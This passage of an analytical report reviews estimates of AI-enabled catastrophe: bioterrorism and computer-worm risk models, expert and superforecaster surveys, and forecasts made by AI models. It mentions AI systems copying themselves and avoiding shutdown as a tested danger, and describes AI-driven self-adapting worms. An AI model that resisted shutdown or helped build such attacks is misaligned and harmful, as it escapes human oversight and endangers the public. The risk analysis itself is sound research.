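| Operational success | 67% (40% to 100%) | 26% (10% to 70%) | 26% (10% to 70%) |
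| Willingness, per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) |
| Willingness with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For all three groups, he estimates a 20% chance (10% to 40%) that a released virus causes an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths (100,000 to 10 million) if it does.

The evidence behind these figures varies a great deal. Universities publish how many degrees they award, and historians have long records of natural epidemics. Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some told Righetti that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

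Righetti's hypothetical trial lasts three months, but real attackers could work for shorter or longer, which makes its results harder to apply to the real world. He estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Yet experts' survey answers imply that, without AI, 63% of graduates' successes would come from those who work for at least a year. AI would therefore add most to the danger by helping people who now give up early.

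The trial would also need more than the 100 participants Righetti gives it. If they were split evenly, probably no more than one person would succeed without AI, compared with five or six with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 116 people in each group, according to the formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for safety trials. Righetti assumes that a second team replicates the result, but a developer with a single trial could not assume that.

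In Hong's laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, a 95% interval for the difference between the two groups has an upper limit of about seven points in AI's favour. A ten-point advantage from AI was therefore unlikely for those models, at least on tasks that stand in for parts of the full process.

### Checking the multiplication

Multiplying the first three inputs for PhD biologists gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year. Science graduates would add 0.0016 and everyone else 0.0005, for a total of 0.0081. If a fifth of attempts cause an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16%, close to Righetti's 0.15%.

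Changing the inputs one step at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Change | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhD biologists' success also doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people also become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

The last figure is again close to Righetti's own result, 1.05%. But the trial measures only the change in the second row, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The other two-thirds comes from his judgement that an AI system able to help graduates this much would help other groups too, and that easier attacks would tempt more people. Both assumptions are plausible, but a developer that ran the trial and got the expected result would have evidence for only a threefold increase in risk. The rest of the sevenfold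 increase would still depend on these assumptions.

The second test has no effect on the result. Righetti expects AI to improve attackers' planning, but he also expects the people who get that far with AI's help to be less able on average than those who get there today. He assumes these effects cancel, so operational success stays the same. If they don't cancel, the estimate could be too high or too low.

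The report is inconsistent about operational success, one of the inputs to the calculation. Its summary table describes this as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of what the figures mean. For science graduates, the report gives operational success as 50%, 33% and 26% in different places, and 26% comes closest to reproducing the results.

A larger problem is that Righetti's death toll for the AI scenario, 14,000 a year, is the median of many simulations, although "expected deaths" normally means the average. The two differ widely here because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. Multiplying 1.14% by 2.5 million gives about 28,000 deaths a year, twice his figure. His 90% range runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, the average is about 58,000, and AI adds roughly 50,000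 deaths a year instead of 12,000. The larger increase is the right one for weighing the cost of safeguards against the lives they would save on average.

Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps people find new viruses that could cause an epidemic. The median rises to 52,000 deaths a year, mostly because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### How many people would try

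Willingness is the weakest input. The range for PhD biologists spans a factor of 100, and there are hardly any cases to base it on. A researcher who reviewed past plots found about two in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic virus if one had been available. Righetti takes this to imply about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. He also considers the rate at which Americans try to assassinate their president, about 0.1 per million. His estimate for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two.

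Public records probably miss many plots. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more, but even they would have trouble telling whether one person in a million has such intentions or one in ten million.

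Raising PhD biologists' willingness from the bottom of its range to the top, with everything else unchanged, increases the annual probability without AI from about 0.05% to 1.25%, which is higher than Righetti's central estimate with AI.

Reporting the result as a multiple of the baseline, as SaferAI does, doesn't cancel out this error. In Righetti's model, PhD biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but science graduates account for 60% of it with AI. A mistake about biologists' willingness therefore changes the baseline much more than it changes the AI scenario. AI multiplies the risk by 17 at the bottom of the range and by less than three at the top.

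The stated uncertainty about deaths per epidemic is just as large, but natural epidemics provide some evidence about that figure. No test of an AI model can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. AI could also change that number, because someone who expects to fail after a year of work may never begin.

### Two sets of headline figures

The undated web abstract of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives lower probabilities than the full report, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, and estimates about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion. The full report cites a paper from October 2025, so it can't be older than that. The web abstract describes the second test as producing "significant results in an operational risk study", and nearly the same phrase appears in the full report's conclusion but not in its own abstract. This is weak evidence that the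 web abstract is an earlier version that nobody updated.

The probabilities in the web abstract match the median answers of the 11 people who reviewed the model, but the deaths don't, since the reviewers' median rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The web abstract also implies a value of $12 million per death, compared with $8.75 million in the full report. So either more than the probabilities changed between the two versions, or the web abstract counts other kinds of damage as well. The full report is the better one to cite because it includes the calculations. The gap between 0.6% and 1.0% is small compared with the full report's 90% range of 0.15% to nearly 13%.

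### A survey on the same danger

FRI asked a larger group about epidemics without showing them Righetti's model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability.

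The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model. According to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 already matched a top team in April 2025, only months after the forecasters gave their answers. By then, AI could probably also give good long-form answers on biological threats, a second ability the participants were asked about.

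The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because a participant who expected no model to pass the test until the 2030s probably imagined that any model able to pass it would also be very advanced in other ways. A pass five years early could mean that AI is more dangerous than the participant believed, or that the test is easier. Hong's trial began two months after the o3 result, and the small effect it found gives some support to the second explanation.

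The answers also seem inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a troubleshooting test. Giving that many people a dangerous practical skill should surely add more risk than a high test score. Perhaps the participants multiplied their baseline by four or five in response to any alarming result, without distinguishing much between results. If so, the survey is better evidence that experts would be worried than of how much each ability adds to the risk.

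In the scenario where half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, the participants estimated that safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. AI companies would keep their models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The estimate is for these measures together, so it doesn't show how much each would reduce the risk on its own.

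| Estimate | Epidemics counted | Annual risk at baseline | Annual risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | Started by lone attackers, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Median of Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| FRI's median expert, if AI matches a top virology team | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| FRI's median expert, if half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | The same | 0.3% | 1.25% |

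The estimates look close even though they count different events. FRI's question includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which should make its figures higher than Righetti's, but it leaves out epidemics that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, which should make them lower. Nobody has worked out the size of either effect, so some of the agreement could be coincidence.

### From an exploit to a worm

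An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to break into a computer. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study what would happen if AI helped more people develop the most powerful exploits, which they call "elite exploits". These work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive remote control, and don't need the victim to click on anything. A worm that uses one can spread to many computers by itself, encrypting or wiping data as it goes.

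Halstead and Righetti use two attacks from 2017 as reference cases. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread around the world anyway. Halstead and Righetti think that either attack could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes to the code.

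In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment, and the short delay suggests that developing the exploits is the hard part of creating a worm. Most of the people they surveyed agreed, often rating it at least ten times harder than the other steps.

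The episode also supports a less alarming reading, since states have carried out the recent major worm attacks even though anybody could download the leaked exploits. Individual hackers may have lacked other skills or not wanted to do that much damage. Halstead and Righetti reply that individuals regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of computers, and stopped when better security made it too difficult. That is good evidence that some hackers will release a worm if they can, but weaker evidence about worms that destroy data, because a hacker who enjoys the notoriety of a fast-spreading program may not want to shut down hospitals.

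Halstead and Righetti consider a hypothetical test in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. They assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. They combine attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage a worm would do, and estimate that expected damage from the first major worm in a year rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

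Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters also estimated the overall risk directly. Between 17 and 21 people answered in each round, from July 2025 to January 2026. Given the test result, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This total is higher than the model's result partly because the model counts only the first major worm.

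A tripling may seem small when a quarter of moderately skilled hackers have gained an ability that almost none had before. The increase is probably no larger because states can already build such worms, so the baseline risk isn't close to zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that states have a 5% chance of releasing a major worm each year and lone hackers have a 0.1% chance. If AI makes the hackers 100 times as likely to release one, the overall probability rises from 5.1% to 14.5%, which is slightly less than a tripling. The overall risk can therefore rise by a modest multiple even when far more people become able to attack.

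The dollar figures are harder to reconcile with past losses. If "tens of billions" means $20 billion, a two- to fivefold increase implies a baseline of $4 billion to $10 billion a year. But WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $1.2 billion a year when spread over 2017 to 2025. The respondents may have been thinking of the worst cases. One $100 billion worm every 20 years would cost as much on average as a NotPetya every two years. With only two modern attacks as evidence, though, the estimate can depend mostly on which worst case a respondent assumes.

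Respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The small number of answers adds to the uncertainty. With 20 respondents, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest. Halstead and Righetti describe their results as order-of-magnitude guides, and the evidence doesn't support more precise estimates.

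### How quickly the worm estimate aged

The median expert expected AI to meet the 25% test in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look too late. They didn't study Mythos's exploits in depth. They don't consider the test met, because nobody has publicly released a version without strong safeguards against hacking, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable, freely downloadable model would meet it.

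The damage estimates for 2026 can't be checked against what happened that year because neither scenario's assumption came true. One scenario assumed that AI would stop improving, and the other assumed that a study at the end of 2025 would show the 25% result.

Respondents also had less confidence in protective measures against worms than FRI's participants had in measures against epidemics. Halstead and Righetti asked about keeping models closed with safeguards, and about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a public release. The median respondent thought both would reduce the risk, but estimates of how much varied widely. Some pointed out that skilled attackers would get around the safeguards, and others doubted that four months was long enough to fix vulnerable systems. One likely reason for the lower confidence is that someone making a virus has to buy physical materials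 from a supplier who can refuse, while someone writing a worm needs only a computer.

The assumption that elite exploits are the main obstacle may be going out of date. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses AI to adapt as it spreads. According to Scientific American, earlier worms followed fixed instructions, but this one can learn and doesn't depend on a single weakness. If such a worm can get into different computers through different ordinary flaws, its author may not need an elite exploit. A developer that tested its model for elite exploits and found none could then still miss the danger. The prototype has run only in an isolated virtual environment, so nobody knows how far it would spread through real, defended networks.

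### What the agreement is worth

Righetti reports that his reviewers' medians were close to his own estimates, and Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the worm risk. In both cases, the people who agreed had read a draft of the report, so they knew the arguments, the historical cases and, for epidemics at least, the author's own figures. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. Righetti acknowledges this and presents it as a trade-off, since better-informed reviewers may also give better answers.

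FRI's participants estimated willingness without seeing Righetti's figures, so their answers provide a rough check on his. They ranged from about 1 to 100 attempts a year per million PhD biologists, at least three times his estimate of 0.3. The reviewers who had read his draft gave ranges much closer to his. The results don't show whether they were persuaded by good arguments in the draft or anchored by its figures.

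Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point, and he was probably right. At 100 per million, his model would predict an engineered epidemic every two or three years, which is plainly not happening. FRI's participants can't have believed in that rate either, since their median estimate for the whole risk was 0.3% a year. Evidently, people can estimate the total risk sensibly and still be far off on one of its parts.

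The six expert reviewers' median for the number of people who could make a virus with AI's help was 350,000, about a third of his 981,000, so they did not simply copy him. Their median probability of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for annual deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Those medians imply that each epidemic would be less than half as deadly with AI. No single expert necessarily believed this, because each median can come from a different person. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap, so even a median similar to his is compatible with deep disagreement among the reviewers.

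The estimates share people as well as arguments. Righetti built the epidemic model and co-wrote both the worm report and the FRI survey, and he used the survey's answers as evidence for several of the model's inputs. FRI chose the five superforecasters who reviewed the model from those who had given good answers in its survey. Agreement among these sources shows that informed people find the reasoning credible and haven't spotted an error of a factor of 1,000. It is much weaker evidence that the probabilities are right, because showing that would require independent estimates or outcomes to compare them with.

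Researchers could measure the anchoring by giving half of the reviewers a draft with the author's actual figures and the other half a draft in which one input is ten times higher, then telling everyone about the change afterwards. If both groups gave the same answer, their agreement with the author would be much stronger evidence for the estimate. But with about 20 respondents, only about ten would read each version, which is enough to detect a strong pull towards the author's figure but not a moderate one.

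## Forecasts of catastrophe by experts, forecasters and AI models

Reviewers of GovAI's epidemic and worm estimates checked someone else's calculation, whereas panels of forecasters usually estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. Published estimates for the years to 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, depending on who is asked and on the exact question.

### How a panel forecast is made

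The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sends a new set of questions each month to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel has 339 experts. They want it to replace bold claims about AI with forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

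What a forecast means depends on how the question was worded. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a given scenario came closest to the real state of AI. The average answer for one scenario was 23%, which FRI first reported as if it were the scenario's probability. But an expert can be sure that 23% of colleagues will pick a scenario and still give it almost no chance of being the most popular choice. After readers pointed out the error, FRI corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

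Each question also needs a resolution rule that states what must happen for the answer to be yes. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because, as FRI explains, Anthropic had already released both models, so a forecaster who had foreseen this kind of intervention would get no credit for it.

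FRI then reports the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 5% and 40%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 9%. The median stops one extreme answer from dominating the result, but it would stay at 0.3% even if the two most worried experts raised their estimates to 90%.

### The odds of a global catastrophe

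In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall estimates.

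| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

FRI describes the difference between the two scenarios as roughly fivefold. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ more than twelvefold, so the fivefold figure understates how much these experts think fast progress matters in the near term.

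The experts' median forecasts are fairly consistent with each other. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall forecast would be the average of the forecasts for each, weighted by their probabilities. The implied probability of rapid progress is 24% from the 2030 figures, 25% from the 2050 figures and 38% from the 2100 figures. These should be equal, because all three refer to progress up to 2030, but they can differ somewhat because progress could also fall between slow and rapid, and medians needn't follow this rule exactly. This consistency doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since the implied probabilities would be the same if every forecast were ten times too high.

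The forecasts depend on what counts as "directly" caused by AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help engineer a virus, one forecaster might count the epidemic as an AI catastrophe and another might blame the terrorist. FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause and calculated the share that each expert attributed to AI. The median share by 2100 was about two-thirds with rapid AI progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave lower shares considered the other dangers substantial even without AI.

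### Smaller harms and cybercrime losses

FRI asked about a smaller AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters put the chance of it happening by 2035 at 50% and by 2031 at 25%. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% gives about a 15% chance by 2031.

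The panel's cybercrime forecasts will be easier to check, because the FBI publishes the losses reported to it each year. Those losses came to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Median expert's forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast that losses in 2031 would be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Losses rose by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach $87 billion in 2031. Both forecasts imply slower growth than this, at 22% a year with rapid progress and 14% with slow progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, since few trends keep doubling every three years. But many of them also wrote that AI-enabled deception would be a main driver of future losses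 and that attackers have the advantage, so it is a little surprising that they expect growth to slow even with rapid progress. They did give a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in that case.

### Why the MIT study's figures are so much higher

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the average expert put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10%, assuming nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That is about 72 times the 0.3% that FRI's panel gave for a global catastrophe by 2030.

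Most of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. On the MIT scale, a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic, so FRI's smaller event is the fairer comparison.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| FRI: AI directly kills more than 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.3% |
| FRI: an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2031 | about 15% |
| MIT: catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030, with cost-effective safeguards | 12% |
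| MIT: the same, with no new safeguards | 21.5% |

FRI put its two questions to the same panel in the same survey, so the jump from 0.3% to 15% can't come from a difference in who answered. On a logarithmic scale, that jump covers about nine-tenths of the distance from 0.3% to 21.5%. This probably overstates how much of the gap definitions explain, because 50 deaths are enough for FRI's event, while the MIT scale's death threshold is more than a million. On the other hand, the MIT scale also counts harms without any deaths or dollar losses, such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. FRI's experts see a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

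Different assumptions about safeguards explain some of the remaining gap. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%, slightly below FRI's 15%. FRI's forecasters could assume whatever response they thought likely.

The form of the question may matter as much. Saeri's experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Psychologists have found that people tend to spread probability over whatever options a form lists, and someone with no idea who did so evenly would put 20 points on "catastrophic". The experts' average answers lean towards the higher levels, so they did have some idea, but a form like this still makes it easy to write 5 or 10 and awkward to write 0.3. In another study, researchers asked members of the public about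 human extinction using two versions of a question, which differed in the examples they gave and in whether they asked for percentages or odds. The median answer was 5% in one version and one in 15 million in the other.

Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very worried experts can raise a great deal. They found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The data are public, so anyone could recalculate the results with medians.

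Selection probably raises the figures further, because people rated only the risks in their own field, and people who study a danger are likely to take it seriously. Some experts nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, for which the estimate stayed above 10% even with safeguards. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

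One way to estimate the selection effect is to compare two groups of experts who answered nearly the same question. In a 2022 FRI tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. FRI's 2026 panel put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The choice of experts therefore made little difference to the 2030 forecast and changed the 2050 forecast by at most a factor of two or three, although events in the four years between the surveys may also have affected the answers.

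The estimates for the 24 risks also can't simply be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability and warn that the risks are likely to be correlated. For instance, a single breakdown in competition between AI companies could cause several catastrophes at once.

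### The 2022 tournament

In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, so differences between their answers come from the people, not the definitions. From June to October 2022, 169 participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, while AI experts put it at 0.35% and 12%. The experts' estimates were 35 times as high for 2030 and nearly six times as high for 2100.

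Participants who thought the risk low argued that killing so many people would be extremely difficult, because millions live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Those who thought it high replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once and might improve itself until it found a way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of such arguments, neither side had changed the other's views much. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about catastrophes from all causes by 2100, with median forecasts of 20% and 9% respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

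The Forecasting Research Institute could not check forecasts for 2100 against outcomes, so for questions beyond 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the others will forecast. Participants who did this well also gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, put the risk by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the whole group. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into the future.

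### How the forecasts have held up

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

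| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have been wrong about all four questions, so four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent mistakes would be. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

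Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

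Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The test is weak because there were only 38 questions and participants' scores didn't differ much. So far, though, neither side's forecasting record up to 2025 is a reason to trust its view of 2100.

The errors on AI give the superforecasters a reason to worry more. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied then raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore increase the superforecasters' estimate several times over, but it still wouldn't match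 the experts' estimate, which would also rise.

Later forecasts have also underestimated AI's progress on tests. Most participants in the epidemic survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match a top virology team only after 2030, but a model did so in April 2025. METR's time horizons have also risen faster than the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's panel expected AI to have a greater impact in spring 2026 than it had expected nine months earlier.

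The best-known error about how much AI helps people in the physical world was, by contrast, an overestimate. Forecasters expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks in Hong's laboratory trial, and 5% did. A catastrophe would usually require both a capable model and effects outside the computer. Since the known errors are underestimates of capability and overestimates of physical effects, nobody can correct forecasts of catastrophe by multiplying them by some factor. The evidence on physical effects is also much thinner, since it comes mainly from one trial.

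### Two sides that did not converge

FRI investigated the disagreement in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. FRI recruited many of the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, or through the effective altruism movement. It chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them does not show how divided experts are in general.

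*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 with participants who were either worried about AI risk or sceptical of it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4.

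Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant work by 2100, so different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive don't seem to explain it either.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried, because they wanted demonstrations instead of theory. The worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without one. FRI calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the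 two groups on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being (40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics). The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

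Readers who commented on the project disagreed about whether that last difference is a fault. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to argue from theory, because the historical record counts against the prediction. But long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one failed to persuade people with good forecasting records who had spent two full working weeks on it.

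Intrusions by AI agents in 2026 were closer than anything available in 2023 to the demonstrations that sceptics said would change their views. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics' views have changed.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Every week each model searches the web and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

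The models' first forecasts, from 10 September, gave a 0.01% chance that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe within 12 months. Their longer-range forecasts can be compared with people's forecasts. Every row below concerns the death of about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
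| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' figures are very close to those of the AI experts in 2022. This may be a coincidence, or the models may have drawn on the tournament's results, which are widely available online and could have been in their training data or search results. If so, their forecasts partly repeat the earlier ones and add little evidence.

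For 2050, the individual models' forecasts range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so both of those must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is well below them. OpenAI built two of the models and Anthropic built the other two, so the forecasts are less independent than four from separate sources would be.

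FRI presents the dashboard as a way to follow changes in risk almost as they happen, but the forecasts can also change because the models do. Suppose the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7% (invented figures). If a new model that forecasts 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to 7% even though nothing had happened in the world. Anthropic released a successor to Opus 5 later the same month. FRI could separate changes in risk from changes in the models by running the old models alongside the new ones for a while.

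AIRO also includes forecasts of how the risk depends on AI progress. The models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a higher score, to which it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%. This increase is much smaller than the twelvefold difference in the expert panel's answers for 2030, but six months of somewhat faster progress is also a much smaller change than a decade of different progress.

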